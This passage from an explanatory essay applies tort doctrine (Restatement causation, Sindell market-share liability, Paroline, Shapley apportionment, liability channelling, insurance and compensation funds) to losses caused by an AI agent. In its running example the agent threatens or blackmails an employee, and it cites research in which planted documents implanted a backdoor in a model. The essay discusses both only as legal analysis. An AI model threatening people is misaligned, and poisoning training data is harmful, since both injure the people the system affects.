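According to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one buyer bid over $32 million for the platform and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. A court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, people with claims against the old company will generally have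 to seek payment from the sale money, alongside its other creditors, rather than from the new owner. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the court would treat the lawsuits. A plaintiff who could also hold Google liable, as Garcia tried to, would be much better off in a state with joint and several liability.

### When many causes were enough together

A court has to decide who caused a loss before dividing it. Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts covers cases like the two merging fires, where each of several acts would have caused the harm alone. In such cases, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm", as quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022). The basic rule does not cover the ship story, which was not enough to cause the harm on its own.

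A comment on section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts might help show how each of many texts can be a cause of a model's conduct. In its example, which Kennedy (2014) recounts in *Paroline v. United States*, three people independently lean on a car at the same moment and it rolls off a cliff. No one person pushed hard enough to move it, but any two would have been enough. The comment treats each person as a factual cause. Stories about hostile machines are a bit like those people, and the same reasoning avoids the odd result that the stories caused the blackmail together but none of them was a cause.

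Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that this approach can count someone as a cause even if their conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. This describes the ship story's author. But even if the author were found to be a cause, they would be liable only if they had also done something wrong. Publishing a story is a good thing to do, unlike leaning on a stranger's car near a cliff.

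Section 36 gives the author another defence by excluding liability for a trivial contribution, one that, in the words Kennedy quotes, "pales by comparison to the other contributions to that causal set". The Restatement sets no numerical threshold for a trivial contribution. Its notes reject the idea that two dozen small contributors could all escape liability because none of them was a cause, but far more than two dozen people have written about AI.

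The exclusion applies only where the contribution was unnecessary. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted were a tiny part of the corpus, but the backdoor would not have existed without them. Someone who planted such documents could not call them trivial just because the corpus was huge.

Someone who planted text in a corpus might instead argue that ordinary fiction would have produced the same threat anyway. Sebok explains in *Damages* that, under section 27, a wrongdoer is still a factual cause of harm even if something else would have been sufficient to cause it. Section 27 leaves open how much the wrongdoer owes. The institute's later work on remedies makes two wrongdoers who each caused the same harm both liable for all or part of the damages. In a corpus, however, the other cause will usually be innocent text.

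### Two hundred makers of one drug

Courts have also helped plaintiffs who know that one of several wrongdoers hurt them but not which one. In a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit his eye. The court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in its 2005 draft, allows this shift in the burden of proof only if the plaintiff sues all the people who created the risk and proves that each acted wrongfully. Nobody could sue everyone whose writing is in the corpus, and hardly any of those writers acted wrongfully.

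California's highest court relaxed the rule in a case about DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell, whose mother took it, developed a bladder tumour and needed constant monitoring for cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (Mosk, 1980), the court ruled four to three that she could proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

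The rule makes sense over many cases because a company with 20% of the market probably harmed about a fifth of the victims. Paying a fifth of each judgment therefore costs it roughly what it would have paid if every victim could identify the right maker. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay a particular woman even though it probably did not cause her injury. He also feared that the few companies in court would end up paying for all the others. In 1988 the court removed most of that second concern by holding that each maker owes only its own share, so victims cannot collect the shares of companies that are not in court.

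Market share liability is a poor fit for a training corpus. Every maker of DES used the same formula, so counting pills was a fair way to measure risk. A film review, a novel and a safety paper are not interchangeable, and nobody knows whether to count documents, words or readers. Sindell was also harmed by pills from one company she couldn't identify, whereas a great many texts may each have contributed a little to the agent's threat. The rule would work better if five vendors had sold copies of the same contaminated dataset and the developer had lost its record of whose copy it used.

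### One of thousands

*Paroline* comes closer to a harm with countless small causes. A woman known in court as Amy had been abused as a child, and images of the abuse spread among thousands of people online. Doyle Paroline, who had never met her, pleaded guilty to possessing two of them. Amy sought nearly $3.4 million from him, mostly for lost income, under a federal statute that required offenders to compensate their victims. The trial judge awarded nothing, because nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller if Paroline had not possessed the images. The Fifth Circuit held that he was liable for all of her losses.

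The Supreme Court voted five to four for a position between them. Kennedy wrote that Paroline should pay an amount reflecting his "relative role in the causal process", which should be neither severe nor token. Judges could consider how many other offenders there were, how many images the defendant had and whether he had passed them on. An equal split among 10,000 people would have come to $340 each, and Kennedy warned judges not to turn the factors into a formula that produced trivial awards.

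Kennedy's reasons for the award weigh against using it as a precedent for charging each author a little. He called the causal rules behind it "a kind of legal fiction" and accepted them because otherwise a person harmed by many wrongdoers would get nothing. The employee, however, can sue a developer whose own contribution is large. Everyone who possessed the images had also committed a crime, which the authors have not, and the statute made payment mandatory partly to show offenders that they had hurt a real person.

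*Paroline* might be a useful model if 50 strangers each planted ten documents, hoping to make office agents threaten people, and no one person's documents made a measurable difference. Each would be a deliberate wrongdoer with a small role. If they had planned it together, a court would not need to divide responsibility, because people who act in concert are each liable for the whole harm.

### An author's $7.75

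Suppose that an agent causes a $10 million loss and that a court assigns 31% of it to all the text about AI in the corpus, the figure that *Alignment Pretraining* yielded on one set of questions. If the corpus held 40 million such documents and each counted equally, an author of 100 of them would owe

$10,000,000 × 0.31 × 100 / 40,000,000 = $7.75.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of them doubtful:

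- The 31% is a share of the loss. It was really a probability of causation, and one too low to pass the more-likely-than-not test.
- There were 40 million documents. This number is invented, and halving it would double the bill to $15.50.
- Every document had the same effect, so a cheerful news item about a museum robot counts as much as the ship story.
- All the authors were at fault.
- The developer owes none of the 31%, although the text would have had no effect on the agent if the developer had not trained on it.

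Even if a court accepted all this, delivering the legal papers to the author would cost more than the $7.75 owed. If every author had written 100 documents, the plaintiff would need to sue 400,000 of them to collect the full $3.1 million. Section 36 is meant for contributions this small. An author whose documents were a thousand times as influential as average would owe $7,750, a significant sum for most writers but still less than 0.1% of the loss. That author would have a better defence in having done nothing wrong than in having contributed little.

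### Averaging over every order

Causal shares are more informative when there are only a few contributors. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group produces among its members, and the same arithmetic can divide a harm. Suppose the expected harm is $10 million if a developer trains a model on its own data and $20 million if it also uses a curator's dataset. A third person plants text that has no effect unless the curator collects it, so the expected harm from the developer and planter without the curator is still $10 million. With all three, it is $45 million. Without the developer, there is no model and no harm.

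One could measure each party's share by how much harm would disappear if that party alone had stayed out. This gives 45 for the developer, 35 for the curator and 25 for the planter. These add up to 105, far more than the total harm, because the parties make each other's conduct more dangerous and the method therefore counts the same harm several times.

Shapley's method calculates the harm each party adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

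| Order of joining | Developer adds | Curator adds | Planter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, curator, planter | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Developer, planter, curator | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Curator, developer, planter | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Curator, planter, developer | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Planter, developer, curator | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Planter, curator, developer | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 80 | 50 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 23.3 | 13.3 | 8.3 |

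In the second row, the developer brings the harm to 10, the planter adds nothing because no one has collected the text yet, and the curator raises the harm to 45. The averages add up to 45 before rounding, so the method assigns all of the harm and counts none of it twice.

To get these numbers in a real case, experts would have to train a model for each combination that includes the developer. That means four models here, 512 if nine other parties might have contributed, and far too many to train for 40 million documents. Researchers can estimate the averages by sampling some of the orders, but they would still have to train many models or approximate the effects of training.

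The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. If the developer bought the curator's business, the two would be one company that causes a harm of 20 alone and 45 with the planter. Their combined share would fall from 36.7 to 32.5, the average of 20 and 45. The purchase would raise the planter's share from 8.3 to 12.5, even if the planter knew nothing about it.

### Why fault changes the shares

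The planter is the only one of the three who wanted anyone to get hurt, but has the smallest causal share, since the formula does not include intentions. Planted text has no effect without both a curator and a developer, so much of the causal share for its effects goes to them.

A court would adjust these causal shares by first dropping anyone who was not at fault, unless strict liability applied. A curator that took reasonable care would owe nothing, even with a causal share of 13.3. A jury would then divide responsibility among the rest based on how blameworthy each was and how much each contributed. It might reasonably assign 70% to the planter and 30% to a developer that had ignored warnings about planted text, making their shares 31.5 and 13.5.

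Deliberate wrongdoing also affects who bears the risk that a contributor cannot pay. Under the Restatement's rules on apportionment, a person who commits an intentional tort is jointly and severally liable for an entire indivisible injury, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. A party that negligently failed to protect the victim from that particular wrong is also jointly and severally liable, at least for the intentional wrongdoer's share. If the planter were anonymous or insolvent, the developer in this example could owe all 45. That seems right, since the main reason to screen for planted text is that the people who plant it can rarely be made to pay.

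### Other ways to spread the loss

A legislature could avoid most of these calculations by channelling liability, meaning that the victim can sue only one party. International treaties from the 1960s do this for nuclear accidents. The plant's operator must carry insurance and is liable even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The operator can usually recover its loss from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

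A similar rule for AI would let the employee sue the developer without tracing the threat to anyone's text. It would protect both authors and free datasets completely, and the developer could still pursue a planter. It would also give the developer a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costing 30 would have prevented the harm of 45. The precaution is worth taking, but a developer that expects to pay only 23.3 saves money by skipping it. Economists call this dilution of liability. Dillbary (2013) notes in *Tortfest* that the literature usually blames it for accidents, though he argues that it can sometimes be beneficial.

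The main weakness of channelling liability to one company is that victims' compensation depends on that company staying solvent. A victim of Character.AI would have gained little from a right to sue only that company. Channelling would also remove the victim's claim against a vendor that knowingly sold contaminated data, unless the law made an exception.

Companies can move losses among themselves through indemnities, contract terms in which one party promises to cover another's liability. A developer might demand one from a data vendor for planted text, or offer one to the freight company to make the agent easier to sell. Indemnities suit parties that know each other and can price the risk, and they do not reduce what the victim can claim. But an indemnity only covers losses that the company that gave it can pay, and a developer has no contract with most of the people whose pages it crawled.

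Contracts could make authors liable even where tort law protects them. Book contracts commonly require the author to promise that no instruction in the book will injure a user, and to repay the publisher if that promise proves false. If publishers license books for training and developers ask them for indemnities, some publishers may try to pass that obligation on to authors too.

Insurance deals more directly with the problem of a defendant that cannot pay. In *Sindell*, Mosk relied partly on manufacturers' ability to insure. Richardson doubted that the smaller drug companies could afford the premiums, and the same may be true of small AI companies. Insurers could charge less to developers that test their agents properly, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. Insurers also have reason to be cautious, because one defect affects every copy of an agent and could produce thousands of claims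 in a week. Liability policies generally exclude harm that the policyholder intended, so insurance would not help victims collect from someone who planted text to cause harm.

A compensation fund could cover the remaining victims. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Claimants do not have to prove that a manufacturer was careless. A levy on developers could similarly pay people hurt by a bankrupt developer's model or by one that nobody could trace. A flat levy would charge careful and careless developers the same amount, so it would have to rise with a company's record of harm to encourage precautions. Congress would also have to decide which injuries counted, and a fund limited to physical injury would not help an employee who had suffered only distress.

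Congress has already used a fund to deal with a harm that had thousands of small causes. In 2018, four years after *Paroline*, it required each offender convicted of trafficking in child sexual abuse images, which includes possessing them, to pay at least $3,000. It also let victims take a single payment of $35,000 from a public fund, so that they would not have to follow hundreds of prosecutions to collect a little from each offender.
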